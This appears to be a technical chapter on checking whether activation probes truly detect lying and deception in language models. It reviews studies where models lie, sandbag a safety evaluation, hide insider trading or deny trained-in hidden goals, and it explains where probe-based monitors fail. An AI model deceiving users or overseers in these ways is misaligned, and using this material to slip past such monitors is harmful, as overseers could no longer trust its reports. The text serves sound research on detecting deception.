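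In another data set, the user asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the researchers counted a true statement as the lie because it broke the user's expectation. A probe trained on those labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of statement. This is well below 0.5, so the probe ranked most pairs the wrong way round, as we would expect if it had partly learned literal truth with the labels reversed. All of these data sets could reasonably be labelled "lying", and a single probe trained on all of them worked well on every set.

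Comparing the weights of two probes, usually by cosine similarity, is a less reliable way to tell whether they detect the same thing. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), ten probes trained on different samples of the same toxic comments had an average similarity of only 0.25. Probes trained on two data sets for orientation had a similarity of at most 0.20 in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), but such a low figure doesn't necessarily mean that the data sets define the concept differently.

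Cosine similarity can mislead because it counts numbers in the activation that hardly vary and so hardly affect the scores. Ying and colleagues correct for this with $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

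Two probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.92, so they point in nearly opposite directions. But if the first number they read has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 0.001, and the two vary independently, the corrected similarity is 0.95, and the probes rank texts almost identically. In the truthfulness experiments, the corrected measure explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe from one data set worked on another, compared with 56% for the ordinary measure. The near-perpendicular probes that Ramaswamy and colleagues found for the same visual concepts may therefore have agreed more than their weights suggest. Testing each probe on the other's data would show whether they did.

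A clean separation between positives and negatives doesn't show that the examples match the concept's name either. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that about 72% of the original pairs for "exfiltration", or secretly moving data out of a system, had their positive and negative labels swapped. The researchers corrected the labels and retrained the probe. For three other concepts, the pairs separated cleanly but contrasted two opposites instead of the concept's presence and absence. For example, pairs for "trust" might contrast trusting people with suspicious ones, and a probe trained on those pairs would give no clear result for a text that has nothing to do with trust.

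A designer can catch some of these problems by sorting unrelated material by the probe's score and looking at the top results. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, which suggests that the vector had picked up business clothing from the example photographs.

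## Checking that a probe measures the concept it is named after

A high AUROC shows that the activations contain something that separates the positive examples from the negative ones, but this may not be the named concept. Suppose a company trains a "cyber attack" probe on attacks written by its own security testers and on harmless requests from ordinary users. A probe that recognises the testers' writing style would do well on new examples from the same two groups, but would miss an attacker who writes like everyone else. A property that accompanies the concept in the examples, like the testers' style, is called a confound.

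### Random labels

A probe can also do well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, checked for this with probes that read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random. For example, "ran" might be labelled an adjective in every sentence. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

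| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Neural network, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the large network could have achieved its accuracy mostly by memorising words, which is a reason to prefer simple probes. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but their selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 points.

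*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the measure because the control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so a probe does best purely by memorising each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on how easily a probe can identify words from the activations, as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. Researchers still use control tasks. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the control score when tracking how well probes can read 12 concepts during a model's training.

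The random labels need some structure for the test to be informative. Any probe would have fallen to chance accuracy on the Toronto researchers' randomised labels, because those labels followed no rule that a probe could apply to new texts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a control that suits monitoring better. Its probes predict success from activations at different positions in a model's reasoning, and success is more common at some positions than at others. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, so a probe that only recognises positions does just as well on the shuffled labels. The real probes beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

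The company with the "cyber attack" probe could shuffle its labels within each group of writers. Because all the testers' texts are attacks and all the users' texts are harmless, shuffling would leave every label unchanged and the selectivity would be zero. The company would learn that it can't use these examples to tell whether the probe detects attacks or the testers' style. But it would have to suspect the style first to know to shuffle this way. If it assigned random labels regardless of who wrote each text, a probe that detects the testers' style would pass.

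### New data and matched answers

Testing on data from another source can expose a confound nobody suspected, provided the new data doesn't share it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes for truth, lying or deception on models playing characters who deny established facts. For example, a model told to be a conspiracy theorist said the government had filmed the Moon landing on a Hollywood set, though it answered correctly when its prompt called it a helpful assistant.

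Most of the probes ranked the true answers above the false ones fairly well. But a probe could do this by detecting which prompt was used, because every false answer followed a prompt that described a character and every true answer followed the assistant prompt. The researchers therefore placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt.

They also built tests in which truth conflicts with a suspected confound. In the compliance test, the model is told to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the false answer is "[11]", which follows it. The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

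| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True statements after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
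| The researchers' own mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The fifth probe shows that contrast pairs with matched prompts can still differ in more than truth. The two replies in each training pair shared a prompt, so the probe couldn't learn to recognise the prompt, and it performed well when both answers followed the character prompt. But the true reply in each pair repeated information from the prompt and the false reply contradicted it. This difference may be why the probe ranked the false answer above the true one in about 97% of comparisons on the compliance test.

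The researchers trained their own probe partly on questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer. They labelled both possible answers by factual correctness, so that following the instruction no longer coincided with telling the truth. Because they designed the data to remove this confound, the probe's perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising. The probe's score of 0.976 under the character prompts is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters.

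Other confounds probably remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the compliance test and on two similar tests, one for how likely the model was to give each answer and one for what its character privately believed. But it scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

### An instruction to lie is not a lie

Bajwa and Poesio trained their deception probes on identical replies labelled by whether the instruction was honest or deceptive, a common method. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) examines what such labels can and can't identify, using a game in which the model is supposed to tell an ally a secret value of 0 or 1 and tell a rival the opposite.

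| Who asks | Secret value | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for the secret value using only conversations with allies. A probe for the answer the game calls for would have exactly the same labels, and so would come out exactly the same. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". With rivals, the two labels are always opposites, so

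$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B on the game until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, the probe trained on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true value in conversations with rivals. By the formula, the same scores have an AUROC of 0.994 for the answer the game calls for. A second probe, trained on both allies and rivals, recovered the true value from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000, so the first probe's low AUROC does not show that training taught the model to hide the truth from probes.

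The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may have read a copy of it. In a variation, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. The probe then did no better than chance up to layer 16 of 42 and scored 1.000 by layer 24, whereas it could read a stated value by layer 4, which is evidence against simple copying. However, that model had only been told to lie, and did so to rivals about 55% of the time.

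The paper then turns to probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions. The label records which instruction the model received, while a monitor needs to know whether it lied. If half the examples have each instruction, and the model lies at rates $d_{\text{honest}}$ and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ when it is supposed to deceive a rival, the two labels agree in this share of cases:

$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\big]$$

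Llama-3.1-8B lied in 11.8% of cases when instructed to be honest and 68.8% when instructed to deceive, so the agreement between the instruction and whether the model lied was 0.785. Gemma followed both instructions every time, so the agreement was 1 and no test on those examples could show whether its probe had learned to detect the instruction or the lie.

In a further test, Jayabahu inserted replies that named no value, so none of them could be a lie. The probes still separated the two instructions with an AUROC of at least 0.989. The AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.95 when both the games and the wording of the instructions were new to the probe. A high score of this kind is evidence that a probe can detect an instruction to deceive, but it is not evidence of whether the reply was deceptive.

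A researcher can test whether a probe also tracks lying by taking only the cases with the deceptive instruction and comparing those where the model lied with those where it disobeyed and told the truth. Jayabahu did this with two probes, each tested on a wording left out of its training. At the last layer, one had an AUROC of 0.607 and the other 0.080. The test needs enough truthful cases, and a model that lies 95% of the time produces only about 25 in 500. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, lied in all 1,490 cases, so the comparison was impossible.

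Jayabahu's results come from a simple game with one-character answers, without rerunning any published deception probe. The results show that the recipe can produce an instruction detector, but not how many published probes are instruction detectors. Bajwa and Poesio's probe did much worse when the replies differed than when only the instructions differed, as we would expect if it partly tracked the instruction.

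The paper also shows that retraining a probe whenever the model or its prompt changes can make the model seem to change more than it has. Jayabahu tested Llama with 14 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. Probes retrained on allies for each version had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 for the true value with rivals, while one unchanged probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000, so most of the apparent change in the model came from retraining the probe. An unchanged probe isn't always better, though. When Jayabahu applied probes trained on stated values to values that the model had to work out, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in one model.

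### Can a probe find what a model believes?

A lie is usually defined as saying something one believes to be false, so a lie detector has to measure belief as well as truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two earlier methods that try to do this and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. They also argued that, for conceptual reasons, the methods were unlikely to succeed even if language models have beliefs.

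One method, from Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. It looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation scores that add up to one, as their probabilities of being true should. If "Paris is in France" gets 0.9, "Paris is not in France" should get 0.1. Other properties can also fit this pattern. For example, the shares of people who believe each statement might also be 0.9 and 0.1. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) gives commonly held beliefs as an example of what such a probe might find instead of truth.

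Labels can help a probe track truth rather than what people believe only on statements where the two differ. A researcher can add popular misconceptions to the training data and label them false. It is much harder to add statements that the model correctly represents as false but the labelers believe, because the labelers would mark them true. A lie detector would be especially useful for such statements.

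One reply is to define belief by behaviour. Von Klinski and colleagues count a model as believing an answer if it gives that answer consistently as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They sampled five answers to each question and kept only questions where the assistant agreed with the facts. This definition lets researchers test for belief without first settling what a belief is. It also counts false statements that a model makes while playing a role as lies. The researchers chose this deliberately because a false statement can harm users whatever the reason for it. But the definition relies on the assistant's honesty, so it can't reveal a belief that the assistant conceals.

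*Are language models rational?* (2024) defends the idea that models have beliefs. Its simplest argument is that models know things, such as the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief. A sceptic could reply that this assumes what it is meant to prove, since a model might answer correctly without knowing anything in the relevant sense. The paper also distinguishes believing from imagining, on the grounds that only a belief is defective when it is false. On this view, a model playing a flat-earther could represent a flat Earth without believing in one, and a good truth probe should distinguish the two.

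Herrmann and Levinstein have since proposed, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), that a representation should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used by the model to count as a belief. These standards make part of the conceptual objection testable. For example, the truth probes of Ying and colleagues would do badly on uniformity, because they worked poorly on replies meant to please the user.

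Researchers can also train a probe for a suspected alternative concept and compare it with the original. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes might track coherence or likelihood, but reports that a probe for what people in a historical period believed was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe. This suggests that the probes measure separate properties, though testing each probe on the other's data would give stronger evidence. These replies make truth probes more credible where researchers can find cases that distinguish truth from the alternatives, but they don't answer the objection for statements whose truth is encoded in the model but unknown to people.

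### Removing the concept

Testing whether a model uses a representation requires an experiment. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed a linguistic property, such as part of speech, from the activations of the language model BERT and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words.

Their method trains a linear probe, removes the directions the probe uses from every activation, then trains another probe on what is left. It repeats this until no linear probe can do better than always guessing the most common label. Removing that many directions could damage the model regardless of what they contained, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. As a further check, they gave the model the correct labels for the property and retrained its last step to use them. If accuracy recovered, the loss of that property could explain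 the damage.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words predicted, before | Property removed | Random directions removed | Property given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |

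BERT clearly relied on part of speech. A probe could also identify where phrases start, with accuracy well above the 59% achieved by always guessing the most common label, but removing that information didn't hurt BERT's performance. The model may have used it in an earlier layer. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the method had to remove 738 directions, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes methods that aim to remove the target information more precisely.

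Many researchers use a shortcut and remove only the probe's own direction. If $\hat{w}$ is that direction scaled to length 1, the new activation is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows why removing a probe's direction can mislead. Suppose an activation stores the same value $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$. If the model also uses the first copy, its performance collapses, and if it uses the second, its performance doesn't change. In both cases, a new probe can still read $y$ from the second copy.

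Jiang removed one direction from small models that had to keep track of a running state, such as how deeply brackets were nested. New probes trained after the removal almost always recovered the original accuracy. Removing the whole set of directions, as Elazar and colleagues did, lowered the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while removing equally many random directions lowered it by under 3%. Retraining the probe after removal is an easy check to add to this kind of test, but it detects only information that a linear probe can read.

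Removing the information a probe detects shows whether the model needs that information, but not whether the probe is named correctly. If a "deception" probe actually detects an instruction to deceive, removing that information might well stop the model from lying, even though the probe is mislabelled.

### When a reliable correlate is enough

A probe can be a useful alarm even if the model doesn't use what the probe detects, as long as the score rises when the danger is present and stays low otherwise. A probe that detects instructions to deceive, for example, could protect a company whose customers might give its model such instructions, but it would be a poor safeguard against a model that had learned to deceive on its own. *Did you lie?* reports that lie detectors worked better on more capable models when researchers prompted the lying, but that every detector based on activations or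 output probabilities did much worse when the lying had been trained into the model. It concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about when a model is lying, but may still help alongside other tools.

Anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour through a probe's direction needs causal evidence. In Jayabahu's game, the probe trained on both allies and rivals was the best detector of the true value. But even very large pushes to the activations along its direction made the model that always lied to rivals tell the truth in at most 2 of 1,000 cases. In a model that had only been instructed to lie, the less reliable probe had more influence on the answers at the layer tested. A team that chose a steering direction by its AUROC could therefore pick one that has little effect on the model's answers.

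Explanations of a model's behaviour need causal evidence too. "The model refused because it recognised an attack" is a claim about what caused the refusal, and a high probe score alone can't support it. Causal evidence also helps when a developer plans to train the model further. If the model doesn't use the information a probe reads, training could change or erase that information without hurting performance, and nothing else would show that the alarm had stopped working. Evidence that the model uses the information makes this less likely, though a model that stores it twice could lose the copy the probe reads and keep the other.

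Because of this distinction, researchers disagree about whether using a probe only as a classifier counts as interpretability research. Some reserve the term for methods that depend on people understanding a model's internal computation. On that definition, a team that trains a probe and acts on its alarms isn't doing interpretability, because it never needs to know what the probe detects. Others apply the term to any method that reads a model's activations.

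A team that uses a probe as a black box can judge it like any other classifier, by its errors on realistic cases and by whether it beats alternatives such as a language model that reads the same conversation. The probe's name then matters little. This approach works for spam or common cyber attacks, where the team can collect plenty of real cases. For a danger that has never occurred, there are no real cases to test on, so the team has to trust that a probe trained on artificial examples of "sabotage" will respond to real sabotage. That trust depends on the probe having learned the concept it is named after.

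## How broad a concept one probe can cover

A "sabotage" probe can catch a form of sabotage that its designers never listed, but only if that form produces activations in the model similar to those from the probe's training examples. A designer who groups many forms under one name is assuming that they all produce similar activations.

Checkervarty (2026) tested this assumption for three concepts in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*. Each concept covers several kinds of conversation, and each kind has its own test set.

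| Concept | An example is positive if | Kinds of conversation |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | a lot depends on the situation | chatbot conversations, clinical documents, doctor–patient dialogues, records of a model using tools |
| Harmful | the reply could lead to harm to a person | two collections of dilemmas, requests where the harmless reply is a refusal, ordinary chats set against harmful ones |
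| Follows the instruction | the reply does what the user asked | failures by needless refusal, stereotyped answers, contradicting a supplied document, embellishment, and two ways of repeating an earlier answer |

The 14 test sets contain 6,462 conversations. Four language models wrote the training examples. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of them, mainly in Gemma-3-27B and again in three smaller models. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its labels rely heavily on language models.

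### How many examples each concept needs

A probe improves quickly with its first examples and then levels off. Checkervarty fitted a curve to each probe's AUROC as the number of training examples $n$ grew:

$$A(n) = L + \frac{U - L}{1 + (n/m)^{-k}}$$

Here $L$ is the AUROC at the start, $U$ is the level that the curve approaches, and $k$ is its steepness. The half-gain size, $m$, is the number of examples needed for half of the total improvement. Suppose the AUROC can rise from 0.5 to 0.9 and $k$ is 1. A probe trained on 80 examples then reaches 0.81 if the half-gain size is 22, but only 0.63 if it is 164.

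The median half-gain size was 22 for "high-stakes", 22 for "harmful" and 164 for "follows the instruction". The concept and the kind of conversation explained 42–45% of the variation in half-gain size. The probed model, the model that wrote the examples and the detail of its prompt together explained less than 10%. Probes could learn all three concepts well, with an AUROC of about 0.98 when the training conversations came from the same sources as the test conversations.

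To find out why one concept needed so many more examples, Checkervarty trained probes on a single kind of conversation and tested them on the others. The table gives medians, first for generated conversations and then for real ones.

| Measure | High-stakes | Harmful | Follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size when training and testing on one kind | 7; 12 | 7; 9 | 11; 17 |
| AUROC on the other kinds | 0.98; 0.87 | 0.86; 0.75 | 0.80; 0.59 |
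| Share of the gain left after removing a kind's own examples | 95%; 95% | 90%; 76% | 67%; 51% |

A probe needs a similar number of examples to learn a single kind of case under any concept, but concepts differ greatly in how much examples of one kind help it detect the others. For example, a probe trained on real cases of needless refusal performed close to chance on every other way of failing to follow an instruction.

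Refusing a harmless request and embellishing a text are both failures to follow an instruction, but they have little else in common, so a probe trained on refusals may learn to detect only refusals. High-stakes conversations may share more, such as talk of injury or illness. This explanation is a guess, because three concepts are too few to show what makes a concept transfer well. The directions in the activations for different kinds were about equally far apart under all three concepts, so comparing them would not have predicted the result.

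### Running the transfer test before deployment

A designer can run the same test without any real traffic. For "cyber attack", they might list five kinds: breaking into a server, stealing passwords, phishing, ransomware and secretly copying data. A language model writes positive and negative examples of each kind. The designer then trains a probe on one kind and scores it on the other four. Repeating this for each kind gives a typical transfer AUROC, $T$.

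Checkervarty converts $T$ into a rough estimate of how many times more examples a mixed set needs than a set containing only one kind. With $K$ kinds, the multiplier is

$$R = 1 + 2(K - 1)(1 - T)$$

If transfer is perfect, $T$ and $R$ are both 1, because examples of every kind are equally useful. If there is no transfer, $T$ is 0.5 and $R$ equals $K$. Suppose the five kinds of attack give a $T$ of 0.75. Then $R$ is 1 + 2 × 4 × 0.25 = 3. If one kind alone needs about ten examples to reach half of its gain, the mixed set needs about 30, and several times that to get close to its final level.

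The estimate came within a factor of two of the measured multiplier for 12 of the 14 kinds when it was based on real conversations, but for only 8 of 13 when it was based on generated ones. Generated examples can make the estimate too low. For "follows the instruction", they gave a multiplier of 3.0, while the measured one was 6.3. A designer who has even a small set of real conversations should therefore repeat the test on them. The test is better at ranking concepts than at showing which kind within a concept needs the most examples.

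More examples don't help if the language model writes them badly. With 590 examples, probes for "follows the instruction" reached an average AUROC of 0.93 when one model wrote the examples and 0.71 when another did, although both models had received a description of every kind of example.

### What counts as deception

Deception is a harder case because people use the word for several things. Suppose a dealer uses an AI assistant to sell used cars. The assistant's prompt contains each car's record, and a customer asks about one car's history.

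| Situation | Assistant's reply | False statement? | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record wrongly shows no crash | "This car has never crashed." | yes | no |
| The record shows a crash | "This car has never crashed." | yes | yes |
| The record shows a crash | "It has had one owner and has new tyres." | no | no |
| The record shows a crash | "I can't see this car's history." | yes | yes |
| The dealer tells the assistant to hide a crash | "It crashed in 2023." | no | no |

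The first reply is an honest mistake. The second is a lie, because the assistant has the correct record. The third may be entirely true but misleads by omission. In the fourth, the assistant lies about what it knows to conceal the crash. A model can also conceal something without saying anything false, as in the third reply or when it deliberately does badly on a test. In the last row, only the instruction is deceptive.

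A monitor for customer fraud should probably catch the second, third and fourth replies. There is no reason to expect a probe trained to detect lies to catch the third, and one trained on deceptive instructions may flag the fifth. Another choice is whether to count role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues count a false statement made in character as a lie, but a company that sells interactive fiction would probably not want an alarm whenever a villain lies.

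### Probes trained on instructions to deceive

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) trained a probe on simple facts, using the same kind of honest and deceptive instructions as Bajwa and Poesio. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) uses a version of this method that leaves out the last five tokens of the reply. The probe's input therefore ends at "The blue whale is the...", before the sentence becomes true or false, and the probe has to rely on the effect of the instruction.

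The original probe transferred well from a very narrow set of examples, with an AUROC above 0.96 in tests where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. But it also flagged some honest replies, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. *Did you lie?* reports an error in the published code for setting the alarm threshold. The original paper claimed that the probe caught at least 96% of deception at a false positive rate of 1%, but the corrected figure is 73.2%.

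Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) then built a broader test, Liars' Bench. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 72,863 lies and honest replies produced by four open models, in seven data sets. In one, a model has to convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In another, a model trained to keep the user's gender secret denies knowing it. On most of the data sets, probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions performed close to chance when the threshold allowed alarms on only 1% of ordinary replies.

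The hardest data set concerns hazardous knowledge. The user announces a harmful purpose, then asks whether the model knows the answer to a multiple-choice question. In an example from *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the user claims to be preparing a cyber-attack on the government. A reply counts as a lie if the model says it doesn't know an answer that it has given correctly elsewhere. The benchmark's probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on these replies, far worse than guessing.

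The wording of the replies may explain the AUROC of 0.12. In this data set, 125 of Llama's 139 lies deny knowledge, compared with 135 of its 2,000 honest answers. Al Zami and colleagues point out that a rule flagging every denial would have an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. The opposite rule, which treats every denial as honest, would have an AUROC of 0.084, so we might expect a similar score from a probe that treats "I don't know" as a sign of honesty. A probe built in the same way at a deeper layer, in the middle of Llama, had an AUROC of 0.936, though it flagged none of the 139 lies at the strict threshold.

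In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) used four of these data sets to test a probe whose training data included fabricated claims. They read the activations of Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, at 20% and 66% of its depth. For comparison, they trained another probe on half of each data set and tested it on the other half, using activations recorded after they asked the model whether it had been deceptive.

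| What the model lies about | Probe trained elsewhere: 20% depth, 66% depth | Probe trained on the data set itself |
|---|---|---|
| Its own nature, such as being human | 0.76, 0.84 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.40, 0.56 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.94, 0.95 |

The last column shows that the activations usually contained enough information to separate lies from honest replies within a data set, but the probe trained on other data had learned something that didn't transfer.

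Adding more kinds of lie to the training data did not fix this. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes with extra examples of fabrication, omission, exaggeration or all three. Which addition worked best depended on the data set and the layer, but it was never the mixture of all three. They used only 1,000 extra examples and ran no significance tests, so this is weak evidence against mixing in general. The result does show that a mixture of different definitions of deception can be worse than any one of them.

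### Sixteen kinds of deception

If one probe can't cover every kind of deception, a designer could train a probe for each. Natarajan and colleagues took 16 kinds from an existing classification, including bluffing, concealment, forgery and white lies. They had a language model write an honest and a dishonest instruction for each kind, and trained a probe on each pair in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

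Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the facts in the replies explained 2.5% and the layer 2.7%. To broaden this kind of probe, a designer should therefore vary the form of deception first, because collecting true statements about more subjects would help little.

The researchers then tested the probes on ten data sets from earlier studies.

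| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| General honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate data | 0.721 |
| Best of the specialised probes for each data set | 0.797 |

The figure of 0.797 is too optimistic a forecast, because the researchers chose each specialised probe after seeing how it performed on the test data, and the best of many probes will look good partly by luck. To measure this effect, they chose the best probe on half of each data set and checked its rank on the other half. That probe ranked first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance, so luck explains only part of the advantage.

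A designer has to choose a probe before seeing the results, so the researchers generated a test set for each of the 16 kinds. The probe for the matching kind beat the general one on 12 of these sets but was among the three best on only eight. Knowing the kind in advance helps, but choosing a probe by the kind's name doesn't reliably find the best one.

The 16 probes also overlapped, so a company that deployed all of them could distinguish fewer than 16 concepts. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.97, and the whole set fell into four groups.

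Specialising can still remove a particular kind of error. In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson under pressure to protect the company's reputation, and truthfully answered a question about known software problems. The general probe flagged this honest reply, perhaps because telling the truth went against the role. The probe for overt lies gave it a low score. On the data set containing such cases, a probe trained on lying under pressure performed much better than the general probe, with an AUROC of 0.697 compared with 0.374, but was still a poor detector.

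### Lies that nobody asked for

The deception that matters most to a monitoring team is usually spontaneous rather than instructed. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares the two in Llama-3.1-70B. Each prompt described a scenario and stated a fact, and the user asked about that fact. In the instructed version, the prompt included an instruction to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. In the spontaneous version, it included a reason to deceive but no such instruction. Another language model judged which spontaneous replies were deceptive.

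| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Instructed deception | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous deception | Instructed deception | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.981 |
| Instructed deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.918 |

The average directions for the two cases had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.011 expected by chance, so they overlapped substantially. Training on spontaneous deception worked better, possibly because its signs are subtler or because its labels came from the replies instead of the instructions. The 0.918 is the best result from several setups.

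Probes that had to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty transferred much worse. Those trained on instructed deception correctly identified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, while random guessing would get 33%. A general "deceptive" alarm may therefore still work in a new setting where more specific labels are useless. Luikham studied one model in scenarios written by another model, and the judge agreed with a person on 82–85% of replies, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

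*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports less encouraging results for detectors tested on honest and deceptive replies from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The detectors had an AUROC between 0.90 and 1.00 when a prompt asked for deception, but between 0.53 and 0.72 when it didn't. At the threshold used, they flagged 9% of the spontaneous lies in the smaller model and 2% in the larger one. The paper does not treat this as strong evidence that the detectors are broken, because the missed lies were subtle. That may be reasonable, but a monitoring team has to expect subtle lies. Luikham's scenarios gave the model a clear reason to deceive, which may have made the deception easier to detect.

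Lying is even harder to detect when researchers have trained it into a model. *Did you lie?* tested detectors on 13 models trained to hide a behaviour and deny it when asked. For the detectors that read activations or output probabilities, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lying to 0.50–0.65 on trained lying. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest replies, so guessing scores 0.5.

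### The case for a broad detector

These failures might come from training sets that were too small and too uniform. To test this, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, with one definition for all of them. An example is positive if the model states something it believes to be false, so misleading true statements don't count. In the training data, the conversation or well-known facts show that the statement is false. For example, a tool reports that a test failed and the model says it passed.

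Most of the examples end with a question about what the model has just said or done, such as "Did you answer accurately?" To use a probe as a monitor, the researchers add a similar question after each action and write the answer for the model, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The probe's output is the difference between the two scores. They tried simple probes that read one token and larger ones that combine activations from several layers and many tokens.

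They tested the probes on models carrying out long tasks with tools. In some runs, the model also had a hidden task that the user hadn't asked for. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 in one collection of tasks and 0.980 in another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that read only the actions. In the first collection, performance was still improving when they reached about 153,000 training examples.

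In those runs, the researchers counted the steps before the model began the hidden task as negatives. The instruction to pursue that task was present throughout, so a probe that responded only to the instruction would have flagged those steps too. This makes the result more convincing than many earlier tests of prompted deception.

The probes also worked on some lies that no reader of the conversation could identify. The researchers used eight models, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They compared a model's denials of its own goal, which were false, with its denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, which concealed what they had learned about the user's gender.

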